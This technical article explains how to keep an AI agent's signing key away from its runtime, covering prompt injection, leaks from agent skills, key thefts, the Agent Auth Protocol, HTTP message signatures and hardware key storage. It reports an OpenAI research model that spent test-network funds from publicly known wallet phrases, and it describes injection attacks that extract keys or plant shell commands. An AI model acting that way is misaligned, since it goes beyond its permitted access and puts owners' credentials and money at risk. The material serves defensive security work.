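# Keeping an AI agent's signing key out of its runtime

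## Why is a signing key at risk inside an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or calling an online service, and ordinary software carries them out. Many services require proof of who is calling before they act. The agent's software can provide this proof by signing the request with a private key, and the service then checks the signature. The easiest place to keep that key is somewhere the agent's software can read it. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes this as the dominant arrangement, with keys in plain files or in the memory of the container where the agent's tools run. The alternative is to give the key to a separate component, the signer, which signs on request and never releases the key.

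### Signatures and bearer secrets

A key pair is two mathematically related values that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private half, the signing key *sk*, secret and gives the public half, *pk*, to anyone who needs to check signatures. To sign a message *m*, software computes a short string σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). The verifier, the service that has to decide whether to act, computes Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) and gets either "accept" or "reject". If anyone changes a single character of *m*, the old σ fails the check. Even someone who knows *pk* and has collected thousands of earlier signatures cannot feasibly compute a valid σ for a new message without *sk*. An accepted signature therefore proves that something with access to *sk* signed exactly this message, but it does not identify who or what signed it.

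A bearer secret, such as a password, API key or access token, is less secure than a signing key because the caller sends the secret itself with each request, and the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. Each use therefore exposes the secret, and the service has to keep something to compare it with. In early 2026, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and write the back-end database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The database held API keys for 1.5 million agents (Fortune, 2026), which were exposed without any mistake by the agents. If it had held public keys instead, someone who read them could not have used them to sign anything, although an attacker with write access could still have replaced a public key with their own.

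That advantage lasts only while the private key *sk* stays secret. Anyone who has a copy can use it from any machine, much like a stolen password. The Protos article *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* recounts an example that OpenAI published. An internal research model had to deploy contracts on an Ethereum test network but had no funded wallet. It looked up publicly known recovery phrases, the word lists from which wallet software derives private keys, and checked 362 addresses. One of them had enough test currency, and the model spent it. The transaction was technically valid, although the coins were worthless.

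### The runtime and prompt injection

The agent runtime is the program that runs the model's loop, together with its tools, subprocesses and memory. In each turn, the runtime sends the model its context, which is all the text the model has to work from, including the user's request, earlier messages and the results of earlier actions. The model sends back text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to run a shell command. The runtime runs the command, adds the output to the context and starts the next turn. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that frameworks such as Claude Code run these commands on the user's machine with the user's privileges. Without a sandbox, a command the model writes can read nearly everything the user can.

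Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in what the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because the user's request and the contents of a web page reach the model in the same stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts carry authority. For example, an email can contain a line telling the agent to open a file and send back its contents. The attacker needs only a way to get text in front of the model, not an account on the machine. A coding agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, including issues, pull-request titles, README files and the source code of dependencies.

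Malicious code is a second way in, and it does not depend on the model. Software packages often run a script during installation, with the same privileges as the user who installs them. A hijacked agent is one whose requests an attacker steers by either route.

### Where a runtime exposes the key

An agent may sign its commits (the recorded changes to a code base) with a developer's SSH private key, which starts out as a file in the home directory or a line in a configuration file such as `.env`. Operating systems usually grant file access by user account, so every process under the developer's account can open that file. The model can read the key through a file-reading tool, and so can any subprocess the agent launches or the install script of a malicious dependency. A passphrase on the key file gives limited protection, because an agent that works unattended needs the passphrase too, so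 it must be stored somewhere the agent can reach.

Agent skills widen the group that can read the key. A skill is a downloadable package of instructions and scripts that extends an agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that in many frameworks an installed skill inherits every privilege of the host process, without anyone approving its access to particular credentials. They list environment variables and the files `.env` and `.aws/credentials` among the places a skill can access. *The OpenClaw Security Saga*, a study by the data-security vendor Cyera, found that over 127 of 1,937 skills from the ClawHub marketplace request private keys or passwords, including blockchain wallet keys.

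A developer might move the key into an environment variable, a named value that the system passes to a program when it starts. Child processes receive a copy of their parent's environment by default, so each command the agent runs may also receive the key. A one-word command can then print every environment variable, including the key.

Software also has to load the key into memory to sign with it. This is true even with a secret vault, which stores credentials behind an interface and releases them when a program needs them. Sambrook and Sovio note that the raw key still enters the receiving container's memory when it is used, and that a dump of the container recovers it. Reading another process's memory is harder than opening a file, because it generally takes administrator rights or permissive debugging settings. A malicious library that the runtime has loaded into its own process needs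 neither, because it already shares that process's memory.

A key can also end up in the model's context, either because the model opens the key file or because a tool prints the key and the runtime adds the output to the conversation. The runtime then sends the key to the model's host with every later call, and an attacker who injects a prompt later in the same conversation can ask the model to repeat it. Debugging statements are a common cause. Chen and colleagues found that 520 of the 17,022 skills they sampled leaked credentials in some way, and that print and log statements accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues they attributed to careless development.

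Li and colleagues found far fewer leaks of this kind. They screened all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, read the flagged cases by hand, and confirmed only 22. They counted a case only if a real secret value reached the output, not just a variable name or a masked preview, which ruled out about 95% of what their detector had flagged. The two teams studied different marketplaces and used different tests, so their figures are hard to reconcile exactly. The stricter count is probably the better guide to how often a published skill prints a real secret on its own. Neither figure covers what a hijacked agent will print when an attacker asks it to.

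Anything in an agent's context tends to end up in its logs too, because runtimes save transcripts and debugging output. Those files may go to backups or monitoring services that never had access to the original key file. ForkLog reports that a security researcher searched the web for the control pages of Clawdbot, an earlier name of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, and got hundreds of results within seconds. He obtained API keys, signing keys and complete chat histories, and could run commands.

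### Documented thefts

The largest well-documented case mostly involved bearer secrets. In August 2025, attackers stole a publishing token for Nx, a popular tool for building software, and used it to release malicious versions on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Each version included a script named `telemetry.js`, which ran after installation on Linux and macOS and searched the machine for sensitive data, according to Datadog Security Labs. The script then uploaded what it found to public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub.

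GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans public code for leaked credentials, recovered 2,349 distinct secrets from those uploads. It counted 1,079 repositories that contained at least one secret, though it often reports this figure as 1,079 affected machines. The most common secrets were credentials for GitHub, npm, Amazon's cloud service and OpenAI. The script also looked for signing keys, such as SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallet files, but these were not among the most common finds.

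The Nx attackers also tried to use victims' AI tools to find sensitive files. A third of the compromised systems had at least one such tool. The script told one of these tools to list sensitive files on 366 systems, but got a list on only 95, and GitGuardian suggests that many of the models refused. The refusals did little to protect the victims, because the rest of the script searched files and environment variables without AI.

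OpenClaw lost signing keys in two separate events in early 2026. In one, a demonstration, Matvey Kukuy, head of Archestra AI, sent a Clawdbot assistant an email containing a prompt injection and then asked the assistant to check its mail. According to ForkLog, he obtained an OpenSSH private key "in five minutes".

The other was a real theft and involved no prompt injection. Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks credential-stealing malware, found that such malware had copied an OpenClaw user's files from an infected machine. One file, `device.json`, held the private key the device uses for signing and pairing, and another, `openclaw.json`, held a gateway token, which is a bearer secret. By Hudson Rock's assessment, a thief could use the key to sign messages as the victim's device. The token would let the thief impersonate the client or, if the assistant's port was open to the internet, connect to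 the assistant. The malware had no module specific to OpenClaw and copied the files in a general search for interesting file types and folder names. The firm's technology chief told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf stealer in circulation since 2018. Sambrook and Sovio conflate the two incidents by citing this malware report as the source for the five-minute email attack.

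Owockibot, an AI agent, published its own wallet keys in February 2026. Those are signing keys, because a blockchain moves funds on any transaction with a valid signature. Nobody can cancel a leaked key, so the owner can only try to move the money before somebody else does.

There is some evidence that extracting secrets from an AI agent by email has become difficult. Willison (2026) reports on a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get secrets out of an OpenClaw test assistant by email, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and had written rules against revealing credentials or running code from emails.

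Li and colleagues took 200 skills that their detectors had flagged, ran them with a live agent, and planted a shell command inside ordinary content, such as the destination field of a travel document. The agent copied the field into the command line it was building, and the shell executed the planted part. The attack worked with 48.5% of the skills, and in nearly all of those cases the command ran in the agent's own shell before the skill started. A model that recognises and refuses a request for its secrets can still fail here, because it is only filling in a form field.

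### How common stored secrets are

Most of the published figures concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that provide those tools. Of these servers, 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard for delegated access that can issue limited, expiring tokens.

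Such credentials often end up in public. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, GitGuardian (2026) found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid. The most common valid types were Google API keys (19.2%) and PostgreSQL connection strings (14%). GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, which often include instructions to paste API keys directly into those files. It also counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services of all kinds in 2025, up 81% from the year before.

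The vast majority of these are bearer secrets, and public repositories are only one place where secrets can be found. The numbers show that people who set up agents routinely leave credentials in readable files, where a private key is just as easy to copy. They do not measure how often signing keys are stolen.

### What a thief gains

An attacker who hijacks an agent can do harm without stealing its key, for instance by making the agent sign a malicious commit. But that signing happens on the owner's machine, where the runtime's limits apply and its logs may record it, and the attacker needs the agent each time. With a stolen key, the attacker can sign any message at any time on another computer, outside those limits and logs. The owner sees no change, because copying the key file leaves the original in place. The verifier receives the attacker's requests, but their signatures pass the same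 check as the agent's own, and an unfamiliar network address may be the only clue.

An attacker who steals an agent's signing key gains what *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) calls reusable authority, the capability to cause more than one operation at a service. The paper calls the usual way of equipping agents "authorization by exposure", because letting an agent act means placing a reusable secret inside its runtime. A prompt injection may last for a single conversation, but if it gets the secret out, the attacker still has access after the conversation ends and after any later repair of the agent.

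On August 28, 2025, a day after the first uploads, the Nx attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, while Wiz counted over 6,700 across 480 accounts, according to SecurityWeek. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in the newly public repositories, 11,168 of them valid. Ganesan describes a worm called Shai-Hulud that also stole npm and GitHub tokens, then used them to publish itself inside packages that its victims maintained.

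Such access lasts until verifiers stop accepting the credential, which can take years. About half of the Nx secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them, although GitHub had already deleted most of the repositories that exposed them. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets the company found in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026.

After a signing key is stolen, its owner must get every verifier that has stored the public key to reject it, and there may be many of them. The owner must also work out which past signatures to trust. A signature carries no reliable date of its own, and a thief can write any date into the message before signing it, so after an undetected theft even signatures that appear old are suspect.

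The rest of the field builds on the idea of separating the key from the runtime, so that the runtime can request signatures but can't make them. A signer outside the runtime holds *sk*, receives the request, decides whether to sign, and returns only the result. An injected instruction to print the key then fails, and a malicious install script can't find the key in any file the agent can read. An attacker can still try to get signatures from the signer, which Sambrook and Sovio describe as a move from reading the key to convincing the agent to invoke it. The protection therefore depends on where the signer runs and what it checks before it signs.

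## How is a request signed when the agent has no key?

*Agent Auth Protocol*, by de Campos and Engida, specifies each step of an exchange in which a separate signer signs for the agent. The protocol lets an AI agent register with an online service and use it. The developers of Better Auth, an open-source login library, maintain the protocol's official software. By May 2026, de Campos and Engida had published version 1.0 and were designing version 2.0, so some details may change.

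### The roles in the Agent Auth Protocol

The protocol calls the signer the *client*. It holds the private keys, offers tools to the agent and communicates with the service. The *server* belongs to the service. It registers agents, records what each one may do and checks their signatures. An *agent* in this protocol is a single conversation, task or session, so two chats in the same application count as two agents and have separate keys.

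The client manages two kinds of key. A host key identifies the environment where agents run, such as a coding tool on a particular laptop, and the client uses it to register and revoke agents. The client also generates a separate key for each agent and signs that agent's requests with it. If someone steals an agent key, the client can replace it by sending the server a request signed with the host key. Theft of the host key is more serious because the thief can register new agents and may be able to replace the host key and lock the owner out. The owner then has to revoke the host another way, such as through the service's dashboard.

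### Registration and the capability grant

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customer emails and issue refunds. The agent must register before its first refund. The model calls a tool named `connect_agent`, giving the service, a reason, and the capabilities (named actions the service offers) it wants. The client generates the agent's key pair and puts the public key in a JSON Web Token (JWT), a small set of named fields with a signature attached. The client signs this token with the host key and sends it to the server with the requested capabilities. Both private keys stay in the client.

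The server can accept the registration immediately or hold it until a person approves. To get approval, it can give the client a web address and a short code to show the user, or it can notify the user directly, for example on their phone. The client asks the server for the outcome every few seconds, then gives the agent its ID and a list of grants. A grant is the server's record that this agent may use one capability, and it can limit the values the agent may supply. The shop's grant might look like this:

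```
{
  "capability": "issue_refund",
  "status": "active",
  "constraints": {
    "amount": { "max": 500 },
    "currency": { "in": ["USD"] }
  }
}
```

The agent can propose these limits when it asks for the capability. The server may tighten them, but it needs a new approval to make them looser than the agent requested. A grant without constraints allows any valid input, including a refund of any size.

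### From the tool call to the reply

A customer now writes to ask for 40 dollars back on order 1182. The request goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a call to the tool `execute_capability`, with the agent's ID, the capability `issue_refund`, and the order number, amount and currency as arguments. The runtime passes the call to the client.
2. The client looks up the web address where the service carries out this capability. The model has named only an action, so it has no say in where the request goes.
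3. The client creates a new token for this call and signs it with the agent's key.
4. The client sends the service a POST request, the HTTP method for submitting data. The token goes in a header, and the capability and its arguments go in the body.
5. The service checks the token and the arguments, then issues the refund.
6. The service replies to the client. The client passes the result to the runtime, which adds it to the model's context.

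The token in step 3 contains these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "NzbLsXh8...",
  "sub": "agt_support7",
  "aud": "https://api.shop.example/agent/execute",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790000060,
  "jti": "a-5521",
  "capabilities": ["issue_refund"]
}
```

The `iss` field is a fingerprint of the host's public key, `sub` is the agent's ID, and `aud` is the intended recipient. The token was issued at `iat` and expires at `exp`, 60 seconds later. `jti` is the token's unique ID, and the optional `capabilities` field restricts what the token can be used for.

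In step 5, the service first confirms that it is the token's intended recipient. It looks up the host and the agent, checks that both are still active, and verifies the signature with the agent's stored public key. It rejects the token if it has expired or if its `jti` has appeared before. Finally, it checks that the agent has a grant for `issue_refund` and that the arguments are within its limits. A request for $5,000 would fail this check, and the service would return an error with the limit and the amount requested. The model can use that error to retry with a smaller amount.

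The information each component has is as follows:

| Component | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The customer's email, its own tool call, the result | The keys and the token |
| Runtime | Everything the model reads and writes | The keys and the token |
| Client (signer) | The private keys, the token, the arguments, the reply | The email that led to the request |
| Service (verifier) | The public key, the token, the arguments | The private keys and the email |

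This separation holds only if the client runs outside the runtime, which the protocol does not require. Better Auth's *Agent Auth*, the official implementation, offers the client as a command-line program and MCP server, but also as a library for agent runtimes. A runtime that loads the library has the keys in its own process.

The token's signature proves which agent is calling, but the 40-dollar amount is in the request body, not the token, and no signature covers the body. Encryption normally protects the body in transit, but only between the two ends of each connection, and many services receive traffic through a gateway that decrypts it and passes it on. A compromised gateway could change 40 to 400, and the token would still be valid. The grant's 500-dollar limit would not stop the refund either.

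The 500-dollar limit may also go unchecked when a capability runs at a separate service. If the service relies only on querying the authorization server to check whether a token is valid, it can't enforce the limit, because the reply lists the agent's capabilities but not their constraints.

### Signing the refund itself

A signer can protect the amount by signing both the caller's identity and the request. *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), by Backman, Richer and Sporny, defines a standard way to do this. Some newer agent protocols build on it. For example, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives every agent a signing key, and the agent identifies itself to services by signing its requests.

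A signature over the raw bytes of an HTTP request would often fail because gateways may make harmless changes, such as reordering headers, changing their capitalization or converting the request to another version of HTTP. The signer therefore chooses which parts of the request to protect (the covered components), writes their values into a text with a fixed format (the signature base) and signs that text. The verifier builds the same text from the request it receives.

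For the refund, the signer takes the order number, amount and currency from the runtime and builds this request:

```
POST /refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.shop.example
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Digest: sha-256=:D40:

{"order":"1182","amount":40,"currency":"USD"}
```

`D40` stands for the SHA-256 hash of the body, which would be 44 characters long in a real request. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find a different body with the same SHA-256 value. RFC 9421 has no way to cover a body directly, so the signer covers the `Content-Digest` header, which contains the hash. The signature base is:

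```
"@method": POST
"@authority": api.shop.example
"@path": /refunds
"content-type": application/json
"content-digest": sha-256=:D40:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-type" "content-digest");created=1790000000;expires=1790000060;keyid="support-agent-7"
```

The first three lines record the HTTP method, the server's name and the path. The next two copy headers. The mandatory last line lists the covered components in order and adds the creation time, the expiry time and the name of the key.

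The signer computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *base*), where *base* is this whole text. It then adds two headers to the request. `Signature-Input` repeats the list and parameters from the last line so that the verifier can rebuild the text, and `Signature` contains σ.

### How the verifier detects a changed amount

The verifier reads `Signature-Input` and checks that the list includes every component it requires. It finds the public key for `support-agent-7`, rebuilds the signature base from the request it received, and computes Verify(*pk*, *base*, σ). It also has to hash the body and compare the result with the `Content-Digest` header.

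Suppose the compromised gateway changes `"amount":40` to `"amount":400` and leaves the headers unchanged. The rebuilt signature base still contains `D40`, so the signature is valid. But the new body's hash is `D400`, which does not match the header, so the verifier rejects the request. A verifier that checks the signature but does not hash the body would pay out 400 dollars.

The gateway could also change the `content-digest` header to `D400` to match the new body. The signature check would then fail, because the rebuilt signature base would contain `D400`, while the signer signed a text containing `D40`. Removing `content-digest` from the list of covered components would also fail, because the list is part of the signed text. Either change would require a new signature, which the gateway can't produce without the key.

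All of this depends on the signature covering the digest. RFC 9421, HTTP Message Signatures, leaves the choice of signed components to each application, which must specify what it requires. A service can therefore follow the RFC and still leave the amount unprotected if it accepts signatures that cover only the method and path.

The signature protects the request only from changes made after signing. If a hijacked runtime requests a 400-dollar refund, the signer hashes a 400-dollar body and every check at the service succeeds. The signer can refuse only if it can read the amount, so it should build the signature base itself. If the runtime sends just a hash or a finished signature base, the signer can't distinguish a 40-dollar refund from a 400-dollar one.

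### Returning a result or returning a signature

In the refund walk-through, the client sent the request itself and gave the runtime only the result. De Campos and Engida also define a `sign_jwt` tool, which returns the signed token to the runtime. They intend it for agents that need to contact a service directly, and expect most agents to use `execute_capability`.

The difference matters most when an attacker controls the runtime. A token from `sign_jwt` is a bearer secret. It expires after about 60 seconds, but services may allow another 30 seconds for clock differences and so accept it for up to 90 seconds. During that time, a hijacked runtime can send the token to the attacker's computer, and the attacker can use it without going through the signer.

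The token also contains no arguments, so an attacker could use the runtime to request a token for a 40-dollar refund and then use it to refund 500 dollars on a different order. When the runtime calls `sign_jwt`, it can limit the token to specific capabilities, as a careful client would. Otherwise, the token covers everything the agent may do at that server.

The `aud` field is meant to stop anyone from using a token at the wrong service, but the runtime sets its value when it calls `sign_jwt`. Some passages of the specification also give this value as the exact address where the capability runs, while others give it as the authorization server's general address. If several services accept the general address, a token for any one of them passes this check at all the others. The exact address is the safer reading because it avoids this problem.

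Replay, or resending a valid token, raises a similar problem. De Campos and Engida require servers to remember each `jti` and reject duplicates, which limits a stolen token to one accepted request. But elsewhere they allow an agent to send several simultaneous requests with one token. A server that permits this has to accept duplicates, so an attacker could make many refunds within 90 seconds. Even if the server rejects duplicates, the hijacked runtime can request a new token from the signer whenever it needs one. The signer may refuse or limit the rate, but it receives only the recipient and the capability names, not a record of what the runtime does with each token.

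DPoP, an optional addition to the protocol, requires the caller to send a fresh proof, signed with a private key, along with each token, so a stolen token is useless on its own. But if the signer holds the proof key, the runtime must get a new proof from the signer for every request, which removes most of the benefit of having a token. If the runtime holds the key, an attacker who hijacks the runtime can create proofs.

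A signer could return an RFC 9421 signature for one complete request instead of a general token. In the shop example, a hijacked runtime could not change the amount, the order or the destination. It could still delay the request until any time before it expires, send it more than once if the service keeps no record of past requests, or never send it and tell the customer that the refund was on its way. How much an attacker gains from a returned signature therefore depends mostly on how much of the request the signature covers.

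With `execute_capability`, the runtime never receives anything it can reuse. A hijacked agent can still request a bad refund, but each request has to go through the signer, which can read and log the amount. Once the owner regains control of the runtime, the attacker has no token to keep using.

This protection makes the signer more complicated. It needs network access and has to handle whatever the service sends back. For a slow operation, it must keep checking for the result and sign a new token each time. It also has to keep tokens from reaching the runtime by accident, for example in a service's debugging output that repeats the request headers. The signer sees all of the agent's traffic with the service, which may include customers' personal data. The extra code runs in the component that holds the key, where a bug can do the most damage.

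### Where the pattern comes from

Programs that sign without revealing a key are much older than AI agents. The most familiar is probably ssh-agent, which holds the keys people use to log in to remote computers. The "agent" in its name is the signing program, not an AI. *SSH Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026), written after ssh-agent had been in use for many years, documents how it works and has since become an internet standard, RFC 9987.

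A program that wants a signature connects to ssh-agent on the same computer. The program sends the data to sign and the public key that identifies which private key to use. It gets back a signature or a failure message. None of the protocol's standard requests returns a private key. Users can set a key to expire after a certain time, or have ssh-agent ask for confirmation before each use.

Users can also forward access to ssh-agent when they log in to another machine. Programs on that machine can then request signatures from the user's own computer, but the key never leaves that computer. If the remote machine is malicious, it can request signatures too, while the connection is open. A hijacked AI runtime can request signatures in much the same way, without having the key.

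Miller notes that a dedicated signer can have a smaller attack surface than a full SSH program with a key loaded into it. This favours a signer that does little besides return signatures over `execute_capability`. For an AI agent, though, it probably matters more that a small signer has to give its signatures to a runtime that an attacker may control. A design could get some of both advantages by keeping the key in a small component and the network code in another, both outside the runtime.

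PKCS#11, a standard interface from the 1990s for hardware that stores keys, works in a similar way. The program gets a handle, a number that refers to a key inside the device. It passes the handle and the data to be signed to the device and receives a signature. The owner can mark the key as non-extractable so that the device won't export it. ssh-agent can also use keys on hardware tokens. It typically loads only the public half of the key and passes each signing request to the token.

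Remote signers for blockchain validators usually need to interpret what they sign, which ssh-agent and PKCS#11 do not require. A validator is a computer that proposes and votes on new blocks of transactions, and it signs each proposal and vote. On Ethereum, a validator that signs two conflicting messages loses some of the money it has deposited. Many operators therefore keep their keys in a separate program such as Web3Signer, which can record what it has signed and refuse to sign any message that conflicts with an earlier one. This prevents conflicting signatures even if the validator software has a bug or an operator accidentally runs two copies of it.

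### What changes when the caller is a language model

The validator's rule is easy to automate because the signer needs only the new message and the record of earlier ones. Refunds are harder. A signer can check that a 40 dollar refund is below a limit, but it can't tell from the request whether the customer is owed the money, because that depends on the order, the shop's policy and what happened to the parcel.

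The caller is also less predictable. An attacker generally has to run malicious code on a machine that can reach ssh-agent to misuse it, but a prompt injection is enough with a language model. The signer may identify the runtime correctly and still be unable to determine whether the request came from the shop's instructions or from a stranger's email.

An operator can't easily solve this with a fixed list of permitted requests. Hardt points out that developers of ordinary software know when they build it which services it will call and what permissions it will need, but developers of agents do not. An agent may discover a new service halfway through a task and ask to register with it. That flexibility is useful, but it lets text the agent reads affect which services the signer contacts.

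De Campos and Engida describe an attack that exploits this. An injected instruction tells the agent to call a discovery tool with the attacker's web address. The client downloads a fake service description from that address, then sends a token signed with the host key to the attacker's registration page. De Campos and Engida recommend that clients look up services in a trusted directory and ask the user before contacting an unfamiliar address. They also recommend adding a proof tied to the specific request, so that the attacker can't reuse the token elsewhere.

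Many agents can operate the user's browser, so an agent could also open the page that asks for permission and click "Approve" itself. Asking for the password again may not help, because the browser may fill it in automatically. For capabilities that change data or act on the user's behalf, de Campos and Engida therefore require servers to ask for physical proof that a person is present, such as a fingerprint or a press on a security key, or to get the approval on a separate device.

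## Where can the key be kept?

The signer can be a background program on the developer's laptop, a service that another company runs, or something in between. A hijacked agent can still request signatures in every case, but the choice affects how hard it is for an attacker to copy the key or bypass the signer's checks, and whom the owner has to trust. The table lists the options roughly from least to most isolated. Owners can combine them, for example by keeping a background program's key in a TPM.

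| Where the key is | Attacker it keeps out | Attacker it does not keep out | Whom the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daemon under another user account | Skills, install scripts and injected commands under the agent's account | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine | The operating system and all its administrators |
| Separate host | An administrator of the agent's machine | Anyone who breaks into the signing host | The signing host's administrators |
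| TPM or phone-style secure chip | Anyone trying to copy the key, even an administrator | Software on the same machine that can send the chip requests | The chip's maker and the software that controls access to it |
| Hardware security module (HSM) | Anyone trying to copy the key, often including a thief who takes the device | Anyone who steals the signer's login to the HSM | The HSM's maker and administrators |
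| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | Administrators and other software on the host | Anyone who can exploit a bug in the protected code, a side channel or, in some cases, physical access | The processor's maker or cloud provider, and whoever writes the protected code |
| Hosted wallet or key service | Anyone who controls only the agent's machine and tries to read the key there | Anyone who steals the credential that authorizes requests | The service's operator and its suppliers |

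### From a local daemon to an enclave

A daemon (a program that runs in the background) with its own user account can keep the key in a file that the agent's account can't open, and take signing requests over a local connection. This costs almost nothing and defeats malware that searches for key files with the agent's privileges. The protection fails once something in the runtime gains administrator rights, which is often easy on a developer's laptop because many accounts can run administrator commands without a password.

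If the signer runs on a separate host, an administrator of the agent's machine has no special rights over it. Guidance from Cosmos, a family of blockchains, recommends this layout for validators, with a firewall between the two machines. The signing host opens the connection, so it needs no open ports. The guidance allows a shared machine if cost is a constraint, but this puts the signer and its credentials on the machine exposed to the public network.

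Keeping the key on a separate host doesn't by itself control who can use it. Cosmos's signer has an optional interface that doesn't authenticate callers, so any program that can reach it can use every key configured there. The default connection to the validator lets the validator check the signer's identity, but not the reverse. Cosmos offers another connection type in which each side checks the other. An AI agent's signer needs this mutual check too, because otherwise it can't verify which machine sent a request.

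A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip, or equivalent firmware, found in most modern PCs. Apple's Secure Enclave and Android's StrongBox do a similar job on phones. The chip generates the key and signs internally, so even an administrator can't copy it. But the chip can't check why a program requested a signature, and according to Ganesan, most desktop operating systems can't prove which process made the request. A daemon therefore still has to control access to the chip. These chips also support few signature algorithms and usually lack the one that Ethereum and Bitcoin accounts use, so they suit keys for logging in to services better than wallet keys.

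An HSM does the same for servers. It handles more requests and algorithms than a TPM, and cloud providers rent out similar protection as key management services. Cosmos advises validators to keep the key that signs blocks in an HSM or such a service, and never in a file on a production machine. The signer logs in to the HSM with its own credential, and anyone who steals that credential can use the key for as long as the credential is valid. HSMs also commonly receive only a hash of the message they sign, so the code that checks a refund's amount runs outside the HSM, where an attacker who breaks into the signer can turn it off.

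A TEE can protect that code as well as the key. It runs a program in memory that the rest of the machine can't read, so the signer can check a request and sign it in the same protected area. The code still has to be correct, because a TEE doesn't prevent bugs in the signer. Researchers have also extracted secrets from several TEEs through side channels, such as timing differences, and through physical access to the machine.

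### Non-exportable keys and attestation

A key is non-exportable if the device that created it has no command to release it in usable form. A TPM may store an encrypted copy of a key on the computer's disk, but only that TPM can decrypt it. If a developer generates a key on a laptop and then imports it into an HSM, the laptop may still have a copy even if the HSM blocks export.

A verifier can't see any of this from a signature, because a key in a TPM and a key in a text file produce the same kind of signature. Attestation provides the missing evidence when the key is registered:

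1. The verifier sends a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip creates a key pair. With a separate attestation key, it signs a statement containing the new public key, the key's properties (such as "non-exportable") and the random number.
3. The verifier checks the statement, using a certificate that links the attestation key to the chip's maker, and stores the new public key.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old statement. Without the certificate, malicious software could create a key in an ordinary file and claim that it came from a chip.

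A TEE's statement can also include a measurement, which is a hash of the code the processor loaded. A verifier that has the expected hash can reject a modified signer. In Ganesan's design, agents in the cloud receive keys only if the measurement of their environment matches the expected one.

The measurement covers only code. Prompt injection changes the text the model reads, so a hijacked agent can have the same measurement as a healthy one.

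### Assurance levels and protection tiers

Every hardware vendor has its own format for attestation evidence, and Ganesan argues that services shouldn't have to understand them all. In his Agent Authenticator design, the signer translates the evidence into a standard format that includes one of four assurance levels, AL0 to AL3. A service could then require AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes a software package, whatever computer the agent runs on.

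Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a protocol for establishing trust between agents and define three tiers of key protection. The two scales compare as follows:

| Protection | Ganesan | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Software key, such as a file with restricted permissions | AL0 | Tier 1, for development and testing |
| Operating system's key store, without hardware isolation | AL1 | Tier 2, for production |
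| Secure chip, with the rest of the machine not isolated | AL2 | No separate tier |
| TEE | AL3, if it also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime | Tier 3, for high-assurance uses |

AL1 also covers programs with no better evidence than a cloud platform's statement of which workload they are.

Zou and colleagues classify operating-system key stores differently from Ganesan. They call Tier 2 "HW-backed" and give Apple's Keychain and Windows's DPAPI as examples. But an ordinary Keychain entry isn't a key held inside a secure chip, and DPAPI normally decrypts data for any program running under the user's account. Ganesan's AL1 is the safer classification unless the owner can show that the key was created in hardware and can't be exported from it.

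Zou and colleagues also say that the private key never leaves its trust boundary at any tier, and that the agent's code gets only an opaque handle. At Tier 1, this is true only if the signer runs under a different account from the agent.

A verifier can judge from the level how hard a key is to copy, but not who can use it. For example, a software key on a well-guarded separate host is AL0, even though the runtime has no access to that machine. A TPM key on the developer's laptop can reach AL2 even if the signer accepts requests from every process there, which may make it much easier to misuse than the software key.

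A verifier also can't learn from the level whether the agent has been hijacked, or whether the signer reads the amount before signing. AL3 requires the TEE to isolate the agent's code too, so a signer alone in an enclave, with the agent outside, doesn't meet it. But putting the agent and the key in one enclave creates its own risks.

A single level also hides detail. A verifier might want to reject one chip model with a known flaw, but "AL2" doesn't identify the model. Ganesan leaves such details out because full attestation evidence can let different services recognize the same device. He says sending only the level reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. He has not built a full version of the system, so there are no results yet on how well the levels work in practice.

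### Splitting the key between two signers

Threshold signing avoids keeping the whole key in any one place. Several parties each hold a share, and a set number of them must cooperate to produce a signature. A 2-of-2 scheme has two shares and requires both. The verifier sees one ordinary signature and one ordinary public key.

A small example with Schnorr signatures shows how this works. Everyone knows the numbers *p* = 23, *q* = 11 and *g* = 2. Public values use arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Secret values and signatures use arithmetic modulo 11, because they serve as exponents of 2 and 2^11 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

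Each of the two parties has a secret key share and a secret nonce share, which is a random number used only for this signature. Each party publishes 2 raised to the power of each of its shares. Both parties use the challenge *c* in their calculations, and its value is fixed at 4.

| | Party A | Party B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key share | 3 | 5 | Never combined |
| Public key | 2^3 = 8 | 2^5 = 9 | *y* = 8 × 9 = 3 |
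| Secret nonce share | 2 | 6 | Never combined |
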